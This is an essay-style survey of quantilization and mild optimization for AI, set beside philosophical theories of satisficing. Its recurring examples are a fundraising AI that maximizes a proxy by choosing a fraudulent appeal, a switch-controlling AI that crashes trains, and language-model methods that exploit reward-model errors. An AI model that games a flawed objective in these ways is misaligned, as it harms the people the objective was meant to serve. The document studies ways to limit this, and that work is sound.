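Sriraman and Block also propose a method whose performance doesn't decline as the number of draws grows. They penalize the AI only for the amount by which an answer's probability exceeds M times its base probability. The best solution is to draw from the base distribution, but only among answers whose scores are in the top 1/M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although their paper doesn't cite Taylor.

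In practice, the AI draws N answers and picks one at random from the best N/M. With M = 10, it chooses from the best 10 of 100 answers, or the best 1,000 of 10,000. More draws only locate the top tenth more precisely, whereas in best-of-n every extra draw increases the optimization pressure. The loss from using a limited number of draws is at most about 1/N.

This result gives quantilization a second justification that doesn't depend on an adversary or on unlimited hidden harms. But it is theoretical, without experiments, and developers would still have to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the standard method unless developers need to increase the number of draws safely, and they say their own method may be too cautious in practice.

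### How accurate would the objective have to be?

A good enough objective would make these limits unnecessary, but it might have to be almost perfect. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which makes two trains crash. The AI's objective has the same values for the first three settings but assigns 1 to the crash, so a maximizer would crash the trains every time.

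Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. If a test of accuracy allows any error, however small, some objective passes it and still leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to the worst possible state. The objective can be right almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at that state. They don't show that training is likely to produce such an objective, and they suggest quantilizers as one way to reduce the danger. A quantilizer's safety would depend heavily on its base distribution. Signal operators hardly ever make trains crash, so a quantilizer based on their behavior would rarely cause a crash. One that treated all four settings as equally likely would cause a crash half the time at q = 0.5.

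Marklund and colleagues ask how much information designers would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a highly capable maximizer. Their lower bound, in bits, is the product of two numbers. One is the KL divergence between two coin flips, which grows as safe outcomes become harder to pick out. The first coin's probability of heads is the lowest acceptable value, and the second's is roughly the value obtained by optimizing an arbitrary objective. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, the divergence is 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits.

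The other number accounts for the chance that the agent cannot bring about a particular safe outcome, so the objective also has to identify alternatives. If the agent can achieve any given outcome only one time in a billion, the designers need about a billion alternatives. The bound is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which an AI company could easily supply.

Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures for a coding agent that runs an energy grid. An outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, so they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. The agent might need millions or billions of alternative outcomes, and it would be impossible to provide that much data.

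This estimate depends on how well the objective generalizes. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so learning that one blackout is bad wouldn't help the agent judge a second. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which all outcomes in a group have the same value. They argue that the bound remains huge because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if a group were as broad as "the lights stay on", a capable agent could nearly always achieve something in it, so a billion alternatives would no longer be needed. The theorem therefore gives strong reason to worry about objectives that have to be specified outcome by outcome, but less reason to worry about those that capture general concepts.

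Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about optimizing a poor objective weakly. They begin with the policies that do best on average for an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes. The agent then maximizes λ, the optimization pressure, times its expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a random choice among those policies. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows, it comes closer to maximizing the proxy.

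The theorem holds if there is some chance that these starting policies differ in how well they really work. However few bits the designers can supply, there is a proxy that uses no more than that many bits, and a positive level of pressure, with which the agent does better on average than it would without any information. Even a little information about which policies are better can therefore help if the agent favors those policies only slightly. For the energy grid, this would mean an improvement on running it without the agent.

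A KL penalty is enough here because the theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and true rewards between −1 and 1. These assumptions rule out a rare outcome that is thousands of times worse than the rest, like fraud in the fundraising example. The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, and doesn't show designers how to find them. A different proxy with the same number of bits could favor the worse policies, and then even slight pressure would do harm.

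## Do the reasons that excuse people from doing their best apply to an AI?

People may be excused from doing their best when it would require too great a sacrifice, but that excuse doesn't apply to a machine that loses nothing by working harder. Doubt about the objective does justify restraint in a machine, but only while the doubt lasts.

### Sacrifice as an excuse

Samuel Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative lets people give their own interests extra weight. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1994) gives a rough formula for it in which M is that weight. A person may do what they prefer unless some alternative is better overall and the preferred act would make others lose more than M times what the person would lose by choosing the alternative.

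Suppose M = 3 and someone would lose 10 by helping. They may decline if others would gain 25, which is less than 3 × 10 = 30, but not if others would gain 40. A maximizing consequentialist would require help in both cases. Scheffler calls the mathematical precision artificial and leaves open how large M should be.

He wants the permission because people have their own projects and relationships, and a morality that counted these only from an impartial point of view would alienate people from their values. He considers instead requiring people to be perfect consequentialists half the time and letting them do anything they liked the other half. He rejects this because it would split each person in two and put no moral limits on the selfish half.

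If an AI sacrifices nothing by choosing the best option, the formula requires it to choose that option. Three times zero is zero, so any loss to others is too much. Suppose the fundraising AI knows that plan C, the matched-gift campaign, has a net value of 40 and that plan D, pressing reluctant donors, has one of 50. A human fundraiser who hates pressing people, and for whom doing it is a sacrifice of 4, may choose C, because others lose 10 and the limit is 3 × 4 = 12. An AI that doesn't mind pressing people has to choose D, because its limit is zero.

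The prerogative also never forbids the best act. Scheffler describes someone whose own project is to bring about the best outcome, and he sees no reason to stop this person, since they are acting on their own values. An AI built to maximize is similar, except that it maximizes a proxy, so permission to do less would not make it any milder.

### Effort as an excuse

In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell measures the burden by willpower instead of sacrifice. He compares two people who could each give the same large part of their savings to charity. One has never considered it and would have to make herself do it. The other set up the transfer while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and now only has to let it go through. They would lose the same amount of money, but Chappell thinks giving is more morally demanding for the first. A lazy person may also find it hard to start exercising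 even though he knows he will enjoy it.

On Chappell's theory, people are morally required to use willpower only up to a limit, which depends on the circumstances. An act is permissible if the agent could not have done more good without exceeding that limit or, when the act itself exceeds it, without using more willpower than the act takes. Chappell sets the limit by asking when a person's choice would show too little concern for others and so deserve blame.

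The effort that can excuse people from doing their best is willpower, such as what it takes to get oneself to the gym, rather than the physical effort of lifting the weights. An AI running on a thousand processors uses a lot of electricity, but it need not overcome any reluctance. If none of its options takes willpower, it is obliged to choose the best one. Chappell accepts that people, too, are obliged to do the best act when it is no burden.

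His rule also covers people who do more than they have to. In an example from the philosopher Joe Horton, a rescuer can save one or both of two children from a collapsing building, and either way the building crushes his arms. He may stay outside, but if he goes in he has to save both, since saving the second takes no more effort. Slater objected in 2020 that this requires all generosity to be efficient. Under the rule, a man who takes his mother out to dinner when he could have stayed at home would do wrong by choosing his favorite restaurant if hers would have produced slightly more happiness overall.

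Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* raises a more serious problem, using a case adapted from Tim Mulgan. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Someone can do nothing, push a heavy sandbag in front of it, or shoot a bystander so that his body stops it. Suppose morality can't demand the effort that either rescue takes, and the shooting takes slightly less willpower than pushing the sandbag. Chappell's rule then permits the shooting. Chappell wants the ceiling on required effort to rise when a little more effort would do far more good. But Slater argues that the amendments he considers either permit similar murders or make the theory too demanding again.

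The trolley case is also a reason not to treat computation as a machine's version of willpower. If saving computation were an excuse, an AI could choose a harmful plan over a harmless one because the harmful one took slightly less computation to carry out.

*When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes that the ratio of an act's benefit to its burden should be high enough. If this were the only test, an AI whose acts carry almost no burden could pass while doing almost no good. With a required ratio of 3, for example, a burden of 0.01 would call for a benefit of only 0.03. Under Chappell's rule, an AI that works effortlessly would have no excuse for doing less than its best. Neither result helps designers decide how hard the AI should optimize.

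### Caution as a reason

The argument for quantilizing doesn't depend on whether maximizing is a burden to the machine. Under that argument, a quantilizer can even count as a maximizer of its proxy score minus the worst hidden harm its designers can't rule out.

U(a) is the proxy score of an action, and c(a) and D(a) are again its hidden cost and base probability. The designers know only that the average hidden cost of ordinary behavior is at most k. Carey describes the AI's task as finding the strategy with the highest expected value of U(a) − c(a) when the hidden costs are as bad as that limit allows.

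To find the worst case, imagine an opponent who hands out hidden costs from a budget of k. Giving an action a cost of x uses up D(a) × x of the budget, because the budget limits the average cost under ordinary behavior. It costs the AI S(a) × x, where S(a) is the AI's probability of choosing that action. The opponent does the most damage by spending everything on an action for which S(a)/D(a) is largest. If t is this largest ratio,

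guaranteed value = expected score − k × t.

By Taylor's optimality theorem, a quantilizer with q = 1/t gets the highest expected score for any given t. So the best strategy overall is a quantilizer, and the designers only have to find the q that maximizes the expected score minus k/q. The table shows this calculation for the five fundraising plans with k = 1.5.

| Strategy | Expected money | Worst expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
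|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20.0 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 45.0 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 50.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Always plan C | 40.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Always plan D | 60.0 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| Always plan E (maximizer) | 100.0 | 15,000.0 | −14,900.0 |

Against the maximizer, the opponent can give the fraudulent appeal a cost of 15,000, because typical fundraisers choose it only once in 10,000 times.

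The quantilizer is still an unusual maximizer because it prepares for the worst case. An ordinary expected-value maximizer would assign probabilities to the possible hidden costs and pick the plan that was best on average. Forethought, a research organization, draws a related contrast with risk-averse AIs that value each extra unit of a resource less than the last. Those AIs can still be ordinary expected-utility maximizers.

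According to Grigore's *Utilitarianism, Consequentialism and Making Room for Supererogation*, the philosopher James Dreier thinks people can also be maximizing when they seem to settle for less. A house-seller who takes a lower price because he would rather not wait is getting what he most prefers. To really settle for less, he would have to turn down the extra money even though he preferred it, all things considered. The quantilizer is like the impatient seller because it accepts a lower payoff without giving up any of the guaranteed value.

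### Would doing less still be allowed if the objective were right?

Tucker distinguishes two kinds of people who knowingly choose less than the best (*How to think about satisficing*, 2016). Mary wants as much good as she can get but gives some up because of a competing consideration, such as someone's rights. Suzy takes what is good enough because that is all she wants. Tucker calls Mary a motivated submaximizer and keeps the word "satisficer" for Suzy.

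Tucker applies the distinction only where people know all their options and how they rank, so ignorance can't be their excuse. Scheffler's agent is like Mary, because she knows that helping would do more good but has projects of her own. Tucker thinks most supposed defenses of satisficing really defend people like Mary. Even Slote's moderate person has a competing reason to pass up benefits, which is that he doesn't need them.

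A quantilizer resembles Mary if we look only at money. It can identify the plan that raises the most, but it gives up some of that money because of possible hidden harms. It resembles neither woman if we look at net value, because it has no ranking of the plans by that measure. It holds back because of this ignorance, which Tucker sets aside.

We can therefore test each justification by supposing that everyone knew the objective was right and the AI's predictions were accurate. The person who would lose 10 by giving others 25 would still be permitted to decline, because Scheffler's formula doesn't depend on doubt. The quantilizer, however, would need less restraint, because its designers would have less hidden harm to allow for.

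| Limit on the average hidden cost of ordinary behavior (k) | Best q | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | Imitates the typical fundraiser |
| 7 | 0.5 | Chooses B 60% of the time, C 30% and D nearly 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | Chooses C 75% of the time and D nearly 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Chooses D 99.8% of the time |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | Always chooses E |

If k is zero, no action that people ever take has a hidden cost. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that the AI can then optimize among those actions. If the designers also knew that unfamiliar actions had no hidden costs, the AI could optimize without restriction. In the fundraising example, the true average is about 1.5, so designers who trusted the figure in the last row would get a fraudulent appeal every time.

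We can also reverse the test by keeping the doubt and removing the personal cost. Scheffler's prerogative then no longer applies, but the argument for quantilizing is just as strong. A successful defense of either one therefore wouldn't support the other.

### Is the restraint pointless?

Critics of satisficing consequentialism object that it permits people to prevent good for no reason, acts that the philosopher Ben Bradley calls gratuitous. For example, if raising 40 is enough, a fundraiser could tell a donor who was about to give 60 to give only 40. In Mulgan's trolley case, shooting Bob achieves about 90 percent of the good that pushing the sandbag would, so a 90 percent standard permits the shooting even if pushing the sandbag is just as easy.

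Some defenders respond by allowing less than the best only when the agent has an excuse. *Accommodating Options* examines Jason Rogers's version, in which an agent who can do better may decline only if the better act would significantly reduce their own welfare or would not do appreciably more good. An AI without welfare could use only the second excuse. That excuse might let the car-painting AI skip a precaution that would raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. But it wouldn't let a fundraising AI that judged by money alone pass up the fraudulent appeal, which raises 40 more than any other plan.

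Tucker defends people like Suzy, who have no such excuse. He argues that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. Someone choosing between 9,000,000 and 9,000,001 units of well-being has a reason to take the extra unit, but perhaps makes no mistake by leaving it, because 9,000,000 is already plenty. Tucker claims only that the main objections to satisficing fail, and he admits that nobody has yet given a good argument for it, so his defense gives an AI designer little to rely on.

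Uncertainty gives an AI designer a better reason to accept less than the best. The 0.2-quantilizer usually chooses C, although D has a net value 10 higher. The designers can't see the hidden costs, so they can't tell that this choice is wasteful. Always choosing D would make it about 20 times as likely as under ordinary behavior, and the guaranteed value would fall from 37.5 to about 30. The quantilizer gives up money in exchange for protection, as a person does when buying insurance. It would also have no reason to turn away part of a donation, since that would lower its score without making it safer.

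This answer justifies restraint only when it reduces the risk. An AI that only has to meet a threshold may give up money without becoming any safer. If the designers learned the true costs of C and D, they should put them in the objective. Restraint would then serve no purpose, and an AI that kept choosing C out of caution would be wasting money.

### If the AI had interests of its own

Perhaps some AIs have interests that morality should count. If so, an AI could decline a task that would reduce its own welfare by 10 and benefit others by 25, just as a person could. But this would only excuse it from tasks that were bad for it, and wouldn't make it optimize any more mildly in the tasks it took on.

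The prerogative could even excuse harmful optimization. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, reads Scheffler as allowing for whatever people naturally want, including things that don't serve their own interests. If raising money counts as something the AI wants, then giving up money is a cost to it. Suppose the hidden cost of the fraudulent appeal were 160 instead of 10,000, giving it a net value of 100 − 160 = −60. Compared with D, the appeal would leave others 110 worse off, but the AI would raise 40 more. With M = 3, the AI could impose a loss of up to 3 × 40 = 120, so the formula would permit the fraud. Comparing the appeal with A, B or C gives the same result.

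Kagan's *Does consequentialism demand too much?* (1984) raised a similar objection about people. Most of us think a person may keep $10,000 instead of spending it to save a stranger's life. The formula counts only the size of each loss, so it seems to also let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replies that the person doesn't lose the same amount in the two cases. A murderer faces horror, guilt, prison and the loss of people's love, so he would probably be better off without the money.

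This reply is weaker when the killer has no qualms, and Scheffler acknowledges that his theory might then seem to reward psychopathy. He answers that some of the penalties aren't psychological, and that killing for gain may still not be good for the killer. He also considers banning people from harming others for their own ends unless the result is best overall. An AI that feels no horror and can't go to prison would be a hard case for his original reply. It would need the ban, which would do more than the prerogative to make it safe.

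Scheffler also suggests that people who make promises usually give up the right to put their own interests ahead of those of the people they promised to help. A hired fundraiser can't neglect the job just because he would rather be elsewhere. This applies less clearly to an AI, because it never agreed to do its work.

Interests would help if the AI cared about the right things. One reader of *When to use quantilization* imagines schools that pay teachers based on whether their students reach a modest test score. Good teachers who care about real learning expect their students to reach it anyway, so they stop teaching to the test, while bad teachers keep teaching to it for fear of missing the target. The lower standard works for the good teachers because they have something better to do with the freedom it gives them. An AI that cared about what its designers really wanted might also use that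 freedom well, but its designers would then have less need to restrain it.

### If the AI acted for someone else

A personal assistant might inherit the prerogative of the person it serves. Suppose an AI manages a woman's savings, and giving away 10 would benefit others by 25. She may keep the money, so it seems reasonable for her AI to keep it for her. If the benefit were 40, she would have to give, and her prerogative would not excuse the AI for refusing. Tucker lists special ties to particular people among the reasons to do less than the most good overall, and an assistant's tie to its user might be one of them.

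This reply does permit the AI to favor the woman's interests, but the AI could still optimize for them as hard as it can. If it made her rich by causing a stock-market crash, the extra weight on her interests would not excuse the damage, and the prerogative would not have made the AI less likely to find that plan.

Delegating work to an AI can also weaken the person's own excuse. If spending an evening at the food bank is a sacrifice of 10 for the woman, she may decline to provide benefits of up to 30. If her AI can arrange the same help at a sacrifice to her of 1, she may decline benefits of only up to 3. On Chappell's view, if an AI had already scheduled a donation, she would be in the sleepwalker's position, since she would only have to leave the donation alone.

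Some permissions don't transfer to an AI at all. *Accommodating Options* defends people's freedom to sacrifice their own interests, even when others gain less than they lose. A man may give up a holiday in Fiji so that a friend can go to Belgium, even if he would have enjoyed Fiji much more than the friend will enjoy Belgium. His permission doesn't cover his AI giving away the holiday without asking him, because the sacrifice is his to choose.

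### If nobody knew which morality was right

Someone who finds both impartial consequentialism and Scheffler's theory plausible is morally uncertain. For people, this uncertainty can count against Scheffler's prerogative, even though it might seem to be a reason for restraint in both people and machines.

Suppose again that helping would leave the woman worse off by 10 and others better off by 25. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that consequentialism is right and a 60 percent chance that Scheffler is. If consequentialism is right, she has to help. If Scheffler is right, she may do either. So helping is certain to be permissible, but declining has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. If she wants to avoid acting wrongly, she should help, even though she thinks she probably doesn't have to.

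She could count her own interests and choose the act with the highest expected value, with all kinds of value combined. That might permit her to keep the money, but it could also make giving it away wrong, because a rule that requires the highest total doesn't allow generosity to be optional.

Moral uncertainty is one more reason an AI's objective may be wrong. An AI surgeon whose objective counts only lives might kill one patient to get organs for five others. Its designers may not know whether the patient's rights outweigh the four extra lives, but they can treat violating those rights as a possible harm that the objective leaves out. A quantilizer based on the behavior of human surgeons would hardly ever kill the patient.

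Here, too, new knowledge affects the two justifications differently. If the woman became certain that Scheffler was right, she could keep her money without worrying that she was acting wrongly. But designers who became certain that they had put the right moral theory into the objective, and who trusted the AI's predictions, would no longer have a reason to quantilize.

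## Is good enough a fixed amount of value or a rank among the options?

Designers who want an AI to do less than its best have to decide how much is enough. Moral satisficers usually define enough as an amount of value. A quantilizer's cutoff depends instead on how an action ranks and how often people would take the actions above it. Given a list of fundraising plans, both rules can select the same ones, but they select different ones once the list changes.

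### Hurka's two kinds of satisficing

Hurka (1990), in *Two kinds of satisficing*, pointed out that Slote's phrase "good enough" is ambiguous. In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is above some fixed level of goodness. In comparative satisficing, it has to be fairly close to the best outcome the agent can achieve.

Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100, the absolute rule's fixed level is 50, and the comparative rule requires half of the largest possible improvement. If a village is at 40 and an agent could raise it to 60, both rules require raising it to 50. If the village is at 10 and the highest achievable level is 30, the absolute rule requires the full 20 points, just as maximizing would, but the comparative rule requires only 10. If the village is already at 60 and could reach 80, the absolute rule requires nothing and the comparative rule still requires 10.

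Hurka accepts the absolute rule for pleasure and happiness. Slote's office worker does nothing wrong by leaving the free snacks alone, and a colleague has no duty to fetch him one, but the colleague would have to help if he were miserable. Hurka rejects the comparative rule because of cases like intense pain. Even if someone could relieve all of a person's pain without any sacrifice, the comparative rule would let them relieve only a reasonable percentage of it.

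In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, a later essay for Byron's 2004 collection, Hurka argues that even the absolute rule is wrong for achievement and knowledge. Someone as gifted as Bach or Einstein could reach any ordinary level of achievement with little effort, and under the rule he would then have no duty to develop his talents further. Hurka thinks people should develop their talents as far as they can.

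A fixed level needs a reason, such as a charity's need for $40,000 to repair its roof. A charity that feeds people in a famine has no such reason, because each further thousand dollars relieves more hunger. Hurka's rule would therefore require its fundraiser to do everything possible. An AI that followed this rule would maximize whenever people were badly off, which is also when its designers would most want it to be useful.

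### A cutoff by rank

In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, Vallentyne (2006) mentions several ways to define a satisfactory act without choosing between them. One requires the act to achieve 80 percent of the greatest possible value, and another requires it to be at least as valuable as 80 percent of the available options. The percentile definition is the closest counterpart in moral theory to a quantilizer's cutoff.

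This rank standard counts every option once, however. Judged by money raised, D is at least as valuable as four of the five fundraising plans, including itself, so D and E pass. If someone adds five plans that raise nothing, C is at least as valuable as eight of the ten and passes too. People could therefore make a mediocre act permissible by thinking of worse ones.

A quantilizer avoids this because it weights each option by its base probability, so useless plans that nobody would carry out don't move the cutoff. But the cutoff moves when people's habits change. Suppose half of all fundraisers gave up and raised nothing, while the rest carried on as before. A 0.2-quantilizer would now choose plan B half the time, as a 0.4-quantilizer did when everyone was working.

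This makes the cutoff strange as a moral standard. Vallentyne defines consequentialism partly by the principle that the value of the available outcomes determines which acts are permissible. If two charities had the same five plans with the same results, but their fundraisers had different habits, a quantilizer would draw the line in different places. A rule based on those habits can still make sense for an AI because, although they don't change how much good a plan does, they affect what designers can infer about hidden harms.

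### Changing the options

With all five plans available, we can set the three rules to agree. A fixed level of 40, a comparative standard of 40 percent of the best score, and a 0.2-quantilizer's cutoff all admit only C, D and E. The table shows which plans each rule admits after each of four changes.

| Change | At least 40 | At least 40% of the best | Top fifth by base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
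| None | C, D, E | C, D, E | C, D, E |
| Only A and B are available | None | A, B | B |
| Every plan costs 200 more | None | None | C, D, E |
| All five plans have equal base probability | C, D, E | C, D, E | E |
| E raises 10,000 instead of 100 | C, D, E | E | C, D, E |

When only A and B are left, no plan reaches 40, so the designers have to tell the AI what to do. It could stop and report that nothing is good enough, which would be useful to know. Moral philosophers, however, usually want at least one act to be permissible. Rogers (2010), *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, quotes Ben Bradley's formula for absolute-level satisficing, which therefore counts an act as right if its utility is at least *n* or if it maximizes utility. This is harmless with A and B, since the AI would choose B. But if the designers set the level at 120 and offered all five plans, none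 would reach it, and the formula would require the fraudulent appeal.

A quantilizer never runs out of acceptable options, because some of what people do always ranks in the top fifth. It chooses B here because B makes up 37.5 percent of the remaining base distribution. But it can't report that every option is bad. If every plan scored 200 lower, the scores would run from −190 to −100, and the AI would choose exactly as before, even though its top-ranked plans would be terrible.

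The comparative rule gives an even odder result with these scores. Its threshold is 40 percent of −100, or −40, so even the best plan fails. Hurka's version avoids this by taking a percentage of the possible improvement, not of the total. Another of Bradley's formulas lets an act fall short of the best by a fixed amount. If that amount is 60, C, D and E pass both before and after the extra cost.

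The quantilizer's problem has a remedy if doing nothing is one of the options and people sometimes choose it. Doing nothing scores 0, which is now the highest score. If a typical fundraiser facing such losses gives up one time in twenty, a 0.1-quantilizer gives up half the time, but it never gives up if no fundraiser ever does.

Equal base probabilities create a different problem. Only E is in the top fifth, so the AI commits fraud every time. The result also depends on how the designers count plans. If they list 100 versions of the standard letter separately, there are 104 equally likely entries, and the chance of fraud falls to about 5 percent. If they instead list 100 versions of the fraudulent appeal, the whole top fifth is fraud. A fixed level accepts the same kinds of plan in every case, though the counting would still affect an AI that picked among the accepted plans at random. Probabilities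 taken from human behavior avoid this problem because the fraudulent versions together still have a probability of 1 in 10,000.

### Stretching the scores

In the last row of the table, the score of the fraudulent appeal, E, is a hundred times as high. The comparative standard rises to 4,000 and only E meets it, so the comparative satisficer becomes a maximizer. The quantilizer still commits fraud once in 2,000 campaigns, because E already ranked first. Unlike a KL penalty, quantilization therefore protects against a proxy objective that greatly overrates an action that already ranks highly.

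The quantilizer also misses opportunities because it ignores how far apart the options are. If plan D raised 6 million instead of 60, with no more hidden cost, the AI would still choose C three times out of four. If B raised 39.99, the AI would still never choose it, even though B would be practically as good as C.

A quantilizer uses expected scores only to rank the options, but the numbers that designers give to individual outcomes can change that ranking. Suppose a new plan has a one in three chance of raising 50 and otherwise raises nothing. Its expected score is 16.7, which is below B's 20. If the designers scored each outcome by the square of the money raised, larger amounts would still score higher, but the new plan's expected score would be about 833 and B's would be 400. The designers therefore still have to decide how much better one outcome is than another.

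Quantile maximization, a rule from decision theory with a name similar to quantilization, doesn't need that information. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) describes a person who judges each action by one quantile of its own possible outcomes and chooses the action with the highest value at that quantile. Someone who uses the median, for example, prefers an action with a better middle outcome, even if its average is lower.

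Suppose the matched-gift campaign always raises 40, while the fraudulent appeal raises 100 with 95 percent probability and nothing otherwise. Their medians are 40 and 100, so a median maximizer commits fraud. A more cautious person who maximizes the 1st percentile compares 40 with 0 and chooses the matched gifts. Both would make the same choices if the amounts were squared.

At its extremes, quantile maximization becomes the older rules of choosing the action with the best worst case or the one with the best best case. Critics of the worst-case rule object that anyone following it would never drive. Intermediate quantiles are more moderate but remain insensitive to rare, extreme outcomes. They also work for outcomes that can be ranked but not measured, such as school grades. Rostek warns against using quantile maximization where the spread of outcomes matters, because it doesn't capture a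 preference for diversifying.

A quantile maximizer's quantile determines which of an action's possible results counts, while a quantilizer's q determines which share of ordinary behavior it draws from. The quantile maximizer has no base distribution and nearly always has a single best action, which it takes every time. Because it still maximizes a score, it offers no protection from harms that the score leaves out.

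### Cutting off the highest scorers

If the worst plans rank at the very top, a quantilizer could discard the top few percent and draw from the plans just below. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, an entry on a question-and-answer site about AI safety, calls this approach plausible but says it has no provable guarantee.

The change keeps Taylor's guarantee but doesn't improve it. An AI that discards some actions and draws from the next fifth of the base distribution still makes no action more than five times as likely as it was in that distribution, so the limit on expected hidden cost stays the same, but the AI gives up the highest scores. The table shows the effect on the fundraising AI, which always draws from a fifth of the base distribution. The guaranteed value is the expected money minus 7.5, the highest possible expected hidden cost when ordinary behavior has an average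 hidden cost of 1.5.

| Share removed from the top | Expected money | Actual net value | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.01% (plan E) | 45.0 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| 1% (E and a fifth of D) | 43.0 | 41.0 | 35.5 |
| 5% (E and all of D) | 35.0 | 35.0 | 27.5 |

Removing only plan E is an excellent idea and gives up almost nothing. Removing 5 percent leaves the charity worse off than removing nothing, because plan D does more good than harm. To choose a cutoff, the designers need some reason to think the errors are concentrated at the top and some idea of how far down they reach.

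If designers knew exactly how the errors were distributed, they could calculate the best rank and always take the action there instead of drawing at random. This does better than quantilizing if their estimate is right, but can do much worse if it is wrong. Suppose again that the quality of answers runs evenly from 0 to 10, and that an error adds 100 points to the score of one answer in a thousand. The top 0.1 percent are all errors, and the answer just below them has a quality of almost 10. But if the error affects one answer in 500, the answer at that rank is another error, with a quality of about 5. A quantilizer with q = 0.03 would still average about 9.5.

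An upper cutoff also takes the design further from moral satisficing. The other principle in Vallentyne's definition of consequentialism is that if one act is permissible, any act with more value is permissible too. If value is measured by the quantilizer's scores, an ordinary quantilizer's cutoff respects this principle, because every action above the cutoff is allowed. A trimmed quantilizer rules out actions because they score so highly. This can be reasonable when a very high score is a sign that something has gone wrong, though it would make no sense if the scores were true values.

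### One reward to maximize, others to satisfy

Developers of language models often use several proxies at once, such as one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They usually combine these in a weighted sum, so more of one can always make up for less of another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) cites Simon and proposes SITAlign, a method that maximizes one main reward, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the expected value of each other reward above a set threshold.

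SITAlign works while the model is writing, without retraining it. At each step, it takes ten likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), estimates how an answer continuing with each would score on every reward, and adjusts their probabilities. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, this adjustment gives extra weight to a reward that is in danger of missing its threshold and no extra weight to one that is comfortably above it.

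To find a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers had a small model, Zephyr-7B, answer prompts from a safety dataset. They scored the answers with a reward model, which gave scores from −36 to 0. They then divided the scores into six equal ranges and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers took −12 as good enough. This is an absolute level in Hurka's sense, although GPT-4's judgments determined its value.

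The researchers then compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted combination of rewards. They measured how often GPT-4 rated an answer at least as good as a baseline model's. The three tests paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humor, and a summary's quality with its faithfulness to the original. In each test, they set the threshold so that answers would match or beat the baseline half the time on the second criterion.

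SITAlign did better than MOD on the main reward in all three tests. It improved helpfulness by 22.3 percent with the harmlessness threshold and by about 10 percent with the humor threshold. MOD did better on the rewards that SITAlign only had to keep above a threshold. When the researchers raised the thresholds, scores on those rewards rose slightly and then leveled off, while helpfulness fell.

SITAlign traded some harmlessness for helpfulness, as its designers intended. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a score of −12 is harmless enough. Nearly one in ten of the answers above that level may still have been harmful. The threshold also applies to an expected score, so a model that was equally likely to give an answer scoring −2 and one scoring −22 would meet it. GPT-4 both helped set the threshold and graded the results, so any harm it tends to fail to detect would have been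 missed at both steps.

The main reward still has no upper limit, and only the KL penalty limits how strongly it is optimized. If the helpfulness model has errors, SITAlign can exploit them as long as the other scores stay high enough. The researchers leave open whether their method reduces this kind of overoptimization.

### Floors and ceilings

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to maximizing even one main goal. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They use "satisficing" to mean meeting several thresholds at once without taking any single objective to an extreme. Exceeding one threshold doesn't make up for missing another.

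One model for moral satisficing is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram with two rings. The inner ring is a floor of basic needs such as health and education, and the outer ring is a ceiling on environmental pressures such as climate change and water use. An AI that improved health and education while using too much water would fail, however large the improvement. If the AI maximized a weighted sum instead, a large enough gain in education could make up for any amount of water use.

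A ceiling of this kind limits what the AI uses up but not how well it scores. A trimmed quantilizer rejects a plan for raising suspiciously large amounts of money, while the Doughnut would reject it only if it exceeded one of the listed limits. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut is less likely to end in a paperclip catastrophe than one told to maximize GDP. That is plausible for paperclips, because turning the planet into them would break every environmental limit, but the Doughnut protects only against the dangers on its list. The fraudulent appeal needs no more energy or water than honest letters, so some other limit would have to exclude it.

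The Doughnut is also an absolute standard that nobody can currently meet. According to O'Neill and colleagues, humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people lack essentials. An AI that could act only if the result was inside the Doughnut would have no acceptable option, like the fundraising AI when it had only A and B. If it instead had to get as close as possible, it would be optimizing again, and it would need a way to compare a shortfall in health with an excess of carbon. The ban on substitution was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

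Their other proposals limit resources directly. Governments could cap the energy that data centers use, give AI developers a fixed amount of computation, or tax resource use so heavily that only worthwhile applications continue. A cap on computation limits how long an AI can search but doesn't change what it searches for, so the AI could still find a harmful plan that takes little searching.

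## Which of the many good-enough actions should an AI take?

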